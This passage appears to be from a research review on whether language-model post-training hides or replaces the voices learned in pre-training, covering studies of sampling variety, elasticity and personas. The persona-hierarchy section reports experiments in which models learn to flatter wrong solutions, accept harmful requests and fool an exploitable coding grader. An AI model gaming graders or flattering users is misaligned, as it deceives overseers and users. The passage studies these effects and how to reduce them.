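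The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the user was supposed to be writing. One explanation Marks and colleagues offer is that post-training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes. If so, the earlier voices may survive in a somewhat altered form. For example, a novelist in a tuned model might be a little more agreeable than the same novelist in the base model. For this reason, Marks and colleagues reject the strictest version of their view, which holds that a tuned model is simply a base model with extra evidence about the context.

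### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 method, is meant to recover lost variety by changing only the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user or a program then picks one joke at random according to those probabilities.

The method rests on a theory about why tuned models lose variety. People who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias, so preference training rewards whatever was already likely. The formula for the optimum shows how a mild bias can have a large effect. Suppose familiarity adds α log π_ref(y | x) to an answer's reward. The new probability is then proportional to

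π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r₀(x, y)/β),

where r₀ is the rest of the reward. If two jokes are equally good and the base model writes one of them twice as often as the other, the ratio after training is 2 to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 3β, it is 16 to 1. At the level of single answers, the second joke has almost disappeared, but the model still ranks it just behind the first.

Asking a model for a list changes what a typical reply looks like. The most typical coffee joke is always the same one, but a typical list of five contains five different jokes. Asking a model to estimate has the same advantage over asking it to emulate.

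Asking for probabilities may not be why the method helps, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, the plain request covered 92.4% of the possible answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 92.8% with GPT-4o, compared with 89.3% and 77.6% for the original prompt. With either prompt, the tuned models could still give answers that repeated sampling might rarely produce.

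*PRISM* (2026) emphasizes that post-training data and the model's learned parameters can reduce variety, as can the way users sample from the model. This limits what a higher temperature or a cleverer sampling rule can achieve. The rare answers may still be possible, because a model at the optimum above would also have different parameters and would still give every answer some probability.

Variety in a list is weak evidence of more than one voice. Five different jokes may all be in the Assistant's voice, and a list of opinions may contain the Assistant's summaries of what other people think. To show that the method recovers earlier voices, researchers would need to compare the style and opinions of longer texts it produces with those of the base model's texts.

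### Elasticity under further training

Further training can also move a tuned model back towards its earlier behavior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity, comparing it to a spring that returns to its original length. They distinguish a pre-trained model's resistance to change from a tuned model's rebound.

To measure resistance to fine-tuning, researchers saved three successive versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones and later versions to imitate earlier ones. The later version reached a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The difference ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, on losses between about 0.15 and 0.32. However, the two directions use different answers as targets, so the difference may only mean that the earlier version's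 answers are easier to predict.

In one test of rebound, they trained models to write positive film reviews, using more examples for some models than for others, and then trained all of them on a smaller number of negative reviews. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews lost their positive tone fastest. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were close to their pre-training distribution. They found the same pattern when they trained models on safe conversations. In both cases, rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

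Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by treating a language model as a way of compressing text. An ideal code based on a model's predictions uses −log₂ p bits for a token the model gives probability p, so better predictions produce shorter files. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. When it compresses a huge collection and a tiny one together, the total length is shortest if it favors the huge one. The researchers compare this to a region that invests in its big city before its villages.

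Their theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset D₁, a small one D₂ and an even smaller disturbance D₃. As D₃ grows, the model's compression of D₂ changes roughly |D₁|/|D₂| times as fast as its compression of D₁. By Šekrst's estimates, OLMo 2's pre-training text was about 6,000 times as large as its set of example conversations. In the theorem's idealised setting, a small disturbance would therefore change the model's fit to the conversations thousands of times more than its fit to the pre-training text.

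The theorem treats the datasets as though the model compressed them jointly, but developers train on them one after another, and the last stage does not directly reward fitting the first dataset. The theorem also assumes that text follows a particular statistical distribution, an assumption Ji and colleagues list as their main theoretical limitation. They did not test elasticity systematically over a model's whole training.

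Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the drift more directly in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They further trained tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on different subsets of an ordinary set of instructions and answers, then calculated how far each model's predictions diverged from those of the original base model and the original tuned model.

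| Model | Further training on | Divergence from base model | Divergence from tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Examples calling for large changes | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random examples | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Examples calling for moderate changes | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Examples calling for large changes | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random examples | 0.55 | 0.11 |
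| Llama 3.1 8B | Examples calling for moderate changes | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, the examples that required the largest changes left the model closest to its base version. This is better evidence of a return to the base version than the film reviews, because nobody chose the data to oppose the earlier training. But even after the largest drift, Llama was still much closer to its tuned version than to its base version.

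Another, simpler explanation is that the training teaches the model to be brief. Bach and colleagues found that the examples calling for large changes were mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification, where the tuned model would have written at length. If the base model's answers are also shorter, training on these examples will move the tuned model towards the base model without recovering anyone's voice.

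### Uncovering a voice or teaching it anew

A model that writes negative film reviews after training on negative reviews may have learned to do so from that training. The same objection applies more generally. If a researcher trained a tuned model on letters from angry townspeople and it then wrote like them, this would not show that a voice from the base model had returned, because the model may have learned the voice from the letters.

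Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, try to avoid this problem by not training the model. They run a small set of texts by a persona through it, score each connection by its size and how active its input is, and switch off the lowest-scoring connections. On dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, this raised Llama 2 13B's score to 42%, compared with 18% for an ordinary prompt. Results were uneven, and some similar personality types remained indistinguishable.

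The method leaves the values of the remaining connections unchanged, but it uses the persona's texts to choose which of billions of connections to keep. That choice can itself carry information about the persona, so the method weakens the objection without fully removing it.

A better control would compare two models. Researchers would pre-train one on text that includes work by a certain kind of writer and the other on the same text with that work removed, then give both the same post-training. Finally, they would train both on the same few samples of that work. If the samples teach the voice from scratch, both models should learn it equally fast. If the samples instead uncover a voice that post-training hid, the first model should need fewer of them and should also express that kind of writer's views on subjects the samples don't cover.

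*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* contains part of such an experiment, with the Assistant as the persona. At the end of pre-training, models that had seen the persona's reflections from the start scored 52.1% on a test of its values, against 49.3% for models that had not seen them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Most of the gap appeared only after both groups had received the same fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuning was identical, the gap must have come from something pre-training left in the models that the earlier test did not detect.

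That test used the probabilities of answer choices, so it might have missed a persona that would have appeared in free text. Still, the experiment shows that training can bring out a persona that a model barely expressed before. The next step is to run it in the other direction, with a voice that post-training has suppressed.

An easier control needs only one tuned model. Researchers could train it on text unrelated to the writer in question, such as ordinary instructions, and check whether the writer's opinions and style become more common. Training can't teach a voice that its examples don't contain. The bird names are a partial example, since a list of outdated names doesn't include the number of states in 1880. A full test would compare the voice that appears with the one the base model had before post-training.

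## The case that post-training replaces them

According to the hiding view, post-training acts as evidence about which character is speaking and leaves the other characters unchanged. Opponents think post-training now changes models too much for that. They think reinforcement learning overwhelms the mix of personas from pre-training and may build new mechanisms that do not imitate anyone in the training text.

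### A voice made unlikely, distorted or lost

The mixture formula helps distinguish three things that replacing a voice could mean. Post-training makes a voice unlikely if it lowers only P(w | context), the probability that writer w is speaking. It distorts the voice if it changes P(text | w, context), so that the writer still appears but writes differently. The voice is lost if no prompt can any longer make the model write as that person.

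Suppose a base model can write furious letters against a planned road, and a developer then tunes it. If tuning only makes the opponent's voice unlikely, a prompt that clearly introduces a furious opponent still produces the same letters. If tuning distorts the voice, the letters grant that drivers have a point and end by offering further help. If tuning removes the voice, no prompt brings it back, and the model would have to learn it from new letters almost as if it had never read any.

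The hiding view predicts the first outcome, while replacement covers distortion and loss. Ordinary tests can confuse these outcomes. In the discussion of *the void*, janus imagines base models that tend to imitate Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot. janus expects that penalising every mention of Sydney would make the model unwilling to talk about the persona, but would be less likely to erase what the model knows. The voice would then seem lost when it had only become unlikely.

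### The argument from optimisation pressure

Evan Hubinger briefly makes the case for replacement in a comment on *the void*. He argues that writing about dangerous AI might shift a persona's odds by a couple of bits, while post-training applies many orders of magnitude more optimisation than that, and the amount is growing. The persona a model ends up with therefore depends on which one post-training favored.

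In the example from the penalised-optimum formula, a reward advantage of 8β shifted the odds by about 11.5 bits and gave the Assistant's voice a final probability of 98.4%. If the Assistant had been four times less likely at the start, its final probability would have been about 94%. With an advantage of 20β, the other voices would have less than one chance in two million from either starting probability.

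Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, expects real training to be "extremely non-Bayesian", so this kind of arithmetic may not describe it. Hebbar thinks optimisation pressure halves the concern about pre-training text at most, and suggests studying how well early biases survive later training.

Sam Marks largely agrees with Hubinger that post-training would outweigh most attempts to improve a model through its pre-training text. He later co-wrote the persona selection model, which is compatible with that view because post-training could have its strong effect by firmly selecting one character. Anyone who argues that post-training replaces the characters must also claim that it builds something that was not among them.

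Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom the Foresight Institute's profile describes as a researcher at Anthropic, makes this case in a forum post under the name Jan. Kirchner finds the simulator view productive for base models but not for tuned ones. Kirchner argues that post-training is no longer so short, and that a lot of reinforcement learning creates new circuits rather than only turning some of the base model's circuits up and others down. Users can still knock a tuned model out of character, but this may be poor evidence that post-training only adjusts existing circuits, because a developer has to block every attack while an attacker needs only one that works.

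Kirchner adds that when a user asks for a restaurant in San Francisco's Mission district, the circuits inside a tuned model concern restaurants and the Mission, not what a helpful AI would say. nostalgebraist asked which published results show this, and pointed out that models do represent the Assistant's character and that narrow training can change all of it at once. The restaurant example would prove little even if it were accurate, because a base model continuing a food critic's column would presumably also use its knowledge of restaurants while still writing as the critic.

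### How much training now follows pre-training

Published figures support Kirchner's claim that post-training has grown, although they measure different things. *Olmo 3* reports that the final run for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days, including roughly nine days of post-training. The improved version, OLMo 3.1, needed three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a larger increase in time than in compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost, and argues that open-model developers generally spend too little on this phase.

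The highest figure is for a specialised product, the coding model Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the compute behind it to the training that Cursor added to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But that share includes other training besides reinforcement learning, and for the previous version, Cursor's additions included more pre-training.

Reinforcement learning may take a larger share of the training budget as models grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculated how to divide a fixed budget to get the highest reward. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% in a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% in one with 680 million. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that data on scaling reinforcement learning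 are thin. It also notes that more reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it previously failed no matter how long it reasoned. This favors Kirchner's idea that training adds something new, though a model could gain an ability without changing its voice.

Compute is also a poor measure of how much training has changed a model, because much of it goes into producing text for the model to learn from. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports about 4.9 million GPU hours for generating and filtering OLMo 3's post-training data. The whole 56-day run on 1,024 processors used about 1.4 million GPU hours, though on a different type of chip. Even during reinforcement learning, some of the compute goes to a part of the system that only writes answers, while another part updates the parameters.

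Post-training can leave most of a model's predictions unchanged. *FIPO* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to reason, describes an analysis in which reinforcement learning left the model's probabilities identical at over 98% of the steps in its output. In a 1,000-token answer, that would leave fewer than 20 places where the tuned model's probabilities differ from the original's. Replacement is still possible, because a few tokens can decide who is speaking. If training changes only the first words of a letter about the road, so that it opens as a balanced summary, the model can follow its old probabilities for every later token and still never write as the furious opponent.

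### Training without the penalty

The formula in which every voice keeps some probability assumes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *DAPO* (2025), another method for training models to reason at length, drops this penalty because such a model can move far from its starting point anyway. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty in general but reports that a weak one, or none, can work better for subjects such as mathematics.

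The guarantee disappears without the penalty. As β approaches zero, the best solution puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, regardless of how likely they were in the base model. In the example above, cutting β to a tenth of its value while leaving the rewards unchanged would multiply the Assistant's odds by e⁸⁰, a number with 35 digits. Real training stops long before that point, but without the penalty, nothing in its objective would preserve the other voices.

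*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, using a model that handles images and text. Without the penalty, the model reasoned better at most stages of training, but it also moved further from the reference model, forgot earlier knowledge, and did consistently worse on general tests. Post-training can therefore cause losses, at least of knowledge, though rewarding a model for solving equations does not directly train how it continues a diary.

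### How tuned models react to their own text

*From Simulation to Enaction*, by Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey, offers more direct evidence that post-training does something other than choose a character. A model never sees the effects of its own output during pre-training, but a tuned model's words become part of its next input, so it could benefit from recognising them as its own. The researchers suggest that such a model moves from simulating the Assistant to "enacting" it, meaning it treats the Assistant's words as its own actions.

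They measured models' uncertainty about each next token as the entropy H, calculated as for survey answers but without dividing by log k. With natural logarithms, e^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. When the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own side of a conversation, the median entropy was 0.02, equivalent to about one token. On ordinary web pages, the median was 1.74, equivalent to nearly six.

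Because conversations may be easier to predict than web pages, the researchers had the tuned Llama model read answers to the same 20 questions from itself and four other tuned models. It was least uncertain while reading its own answers, especially when they appeared in the Assistant's turn. The other four models were also least uncertain about their own answers, so Llama's answers were not just easier for every model to predict. The base version of Llama was roughly equally uncertain about all the answers.

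The effect was missing in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. OLMo 3 32B, whose developers released a version from each training stage, shows when the effect develops. The base model did not react differently to its own text. After supervised fine-tuning, the model did so only in the Assistant's turns. Preference training extended the effect to the user's turns and to plain text, and reinforcement learning strengthened it, most of all outside the Assistant's turns. This spread matters more to the question of replacement than the size of the effect, because it shows that post-training on conversations can change how a model handles other text.

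The researchers also asked the models to play a pirate or a scientist. Even in these roles, each model was least uncertain about text it had written itself. Llama also wrote and read text in eight different roles. Its uncertainty was lower when the two roles matched, and lowest when both were the ordinary Assistant. The base model showed a much weaker version of this pattern. A tuned model can therefore play someone else, but with slightly less confidence.

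Part of the explanation seems to be a mechanism that base models already have. A predictable token tends to make a model more certain about the next one, and a surprising token makes it less certain. The researchers fitted the relation

ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + b,

where S is the surprise of the latest token, or −log p for a token of probability p, and ΔH is the change in entropy that follows it. The sensitivity a was similar in all conditions. The constant b was strongly negative in the chat format, which means the tuned model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. On web text, b was near zero for both the tuned and the base model. In this respect the tuned model behaves like its base when it reads ordinary documents.

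In the experiment with eight vague prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the tuned model covered fewer topics than its base and repeated its most common topic more often. To test whether the tuned model's topic was already set before its first word, the researchers wrote the opening words of some answers, such as "Haggis is". The tuned model was more uncertain about the rest of the answer when the user had asked for any food than when the user had asked about haggis. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because naming a food narrowed down the open question.

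The tuned Llama could often report that someone else had started its answer, giving this verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five subjects. The researchers then replaced its stored activity for the user's question with its activity for the matching specific question. The probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth, which suggests that the model compares its answer with a stored plan.

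Planning what to say is hard to reconcile with the twenty-questions picture, in which a chatbot has chosen nothing in advance. But it is compatible with a persona from pre-training, since a person also decides on a topic before speaking. These experiments measured certainty and topics, not opinions or style. They also used fairly simple prompts and models much weaker than the strongest ones.

### A default persona underneath the others

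Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a tuned model's default persona affects what it writes even when the prompt assigns another one. They trained the tuned model Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt (the background instruction at the start of a conversation), to accept harmful requests. They then prompted both the original and the retrained model to refuse or accept.

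| System prompt | Original model accepts | Retrained model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Instruction to refuse | 0% | 26.2% |
| Instruction to accept | 76.1% | 100% |

The instruction greatly changed each model's behavior, but not completely. The original model still declined about a quarter of the requests when told to accept them, and the retrained one accepted about a quarter when told to refuse.

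To study this more widely, the researchers trained two tuned models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on four habits, such as mentioning goblins or praising a user's wrong solution. They used 15 system prompts for each habit, which made 120 trained models. For each one, they calculated how much more often the habit appeared under the training prompt than under other prompts. Before training, they also measured how far that prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The larger this shift, the more the habit stayed with the training prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Habits learned as "a helpful assistant" spread to other characters.

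Replacing internal activity with that of the untrained model suggests why some habits spread more widely than others. Habits that spread widely depended more on activity at the markers that open the Assistant's turn, which are the same under every system prompt, while those that stayed in place depended more on activity at the system prompt itself.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance deliberately, by training a "Playful Mentor" persona to answer as the default persona would on ordinary web text. When they later taught the mentor to cheat on coding tasks, the difference in cheating between the mentor and other characters fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. Making the mentor resemble other characters had smaller effects. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers altered the supposed cause.

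A final experiment used reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader that models could fool. Without any penalty, Qwen3-4B fooled the grader in 42 to 55% of answers, depending on the system prompt, and a prompt that forbade cheating made no difference. The usual penalty for diverging from the starting model stopped the cheating but also prevented most of the improvement in accuracy. A penalty that applied only to the model's default behavior cut cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt and kept most of the improvement.

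If this account is right, a tuned model that speaks as a Republican or a Victorian novelist is still partly the Assistant. This would distort the character's voice and could contribute to the exaggerated differences between political groups in tuned models' answers, but it doesn't show that any voice is lost. All the starting models were already tuned, so the study doesn't show how the same characters sound in a base model. It also used the chat template throughout. If the default persona acts mainly through the markers that open the Assistant's turn, its influence may be weaker in plain text, which has no such markers.

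### Where the two views predict different results

Under both views, the model should speak as the Assistant in everyday conversation. The views differ on what happens when researchers make another voice likely or try to bring it back.

| Test | If post-training hides the voice | If post-training replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare contexts | Tuned and base models write alike once the writer is clear | The Assistant's habits remain |
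| Long transcripts | The tuned model gets closer to the base model as the text grows | It stays different or drifts towards the Assistant |
| Internal probes | The base model's representation of the writer still works | It has changed or no longer affects the output |
| Retraining | A few samples restore the voice, including views they don't mention | The model needs about as many as one that never knew the voice |

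Rare contexts are texts unlike anything in post-training, such as a parish newsletter. Kwon and Zou's texts without a chat template suggest hiding, but there were no base models for comparison. The coin toss that Claude decided in the Assistant's favor suggests distortion. A cleaner test would give a base model and its tuned version the same rare openings in plain text and compare the style and opinions of what they write.

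Long transcripts can show whether tuning has made a voice unlikely or distorted it. Suppose tuning has reduced the odds of a novelist's voice to one in a million, and each sentence of the novelist's prose is twice as likely from the novelist as from the Assistant. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 for the novelist. If tuning only made the voice unlikely, it should therefore return in full. More text will also raise the novelist's odds if the voice is distorted, but it won't correct how the model writes the novelist.

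Once the tuned model starts writing the novel itself, it may recognise its own sentences and grow more certain with each one. The text might then narrow in a way the base model's would not. *From Simulation to Enaction* makes this plausible, but its topic experiment covered only the first 300 tokens of each answer. Zhao and colleagues used fixed system prompts and leave open whether their results extend to characters established by a document or a long conversation. A test would also have to rule out copying from the opening pages, for example by moving the story to subjects they don't cover.

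Evidence from internal probes is mixed so far. *From Simulation to Enaction* compared how base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B represent eight quantities related to uncertainty and surprise, using the cosine similarity between matching directions in one layer. The similarity was between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight when the tuned model read web text, but negative for all eight, from −0.06 to −0.38, when it wrote its own replies. For six of the quantities, the values kept much the same arrangement, as if the representation had only been rotated.

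This fits the view that post-training changes the Assistant's own turns but leaves the handling of other people's text largely intact. But uncertainty and surprise are not voices, and the persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed through post-training, which are closer, cover only broad traits. Finding a representation also doesn't show that it has much effect on the model. Researchers could read the tuned Llama's uncertainty from its internal activity, but steering along that representation hardly changed how uncertain it was.

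The best evidence that a voice has been lost would be the amount of data needed to restore it. Bach and colleagues showed that further training on ordinary instructions can move a tuned model part of the way back to its base, but they measured overall predictions, not any one writer's voice. Minder and colleagues showed that a persona barely visible after pre-training can emerge with later training, which is a reason not to declare a voice lost too soon. An experiment that tries to restore a voice must also control for earlier fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues found that after training on goblins, a habit of flattery learned under another prompt spread more widely, and the gap in flattery between prompts fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. A voice that returns quickly across prompts might therefore do so because of earlier fine-tuning rather than pre-training.
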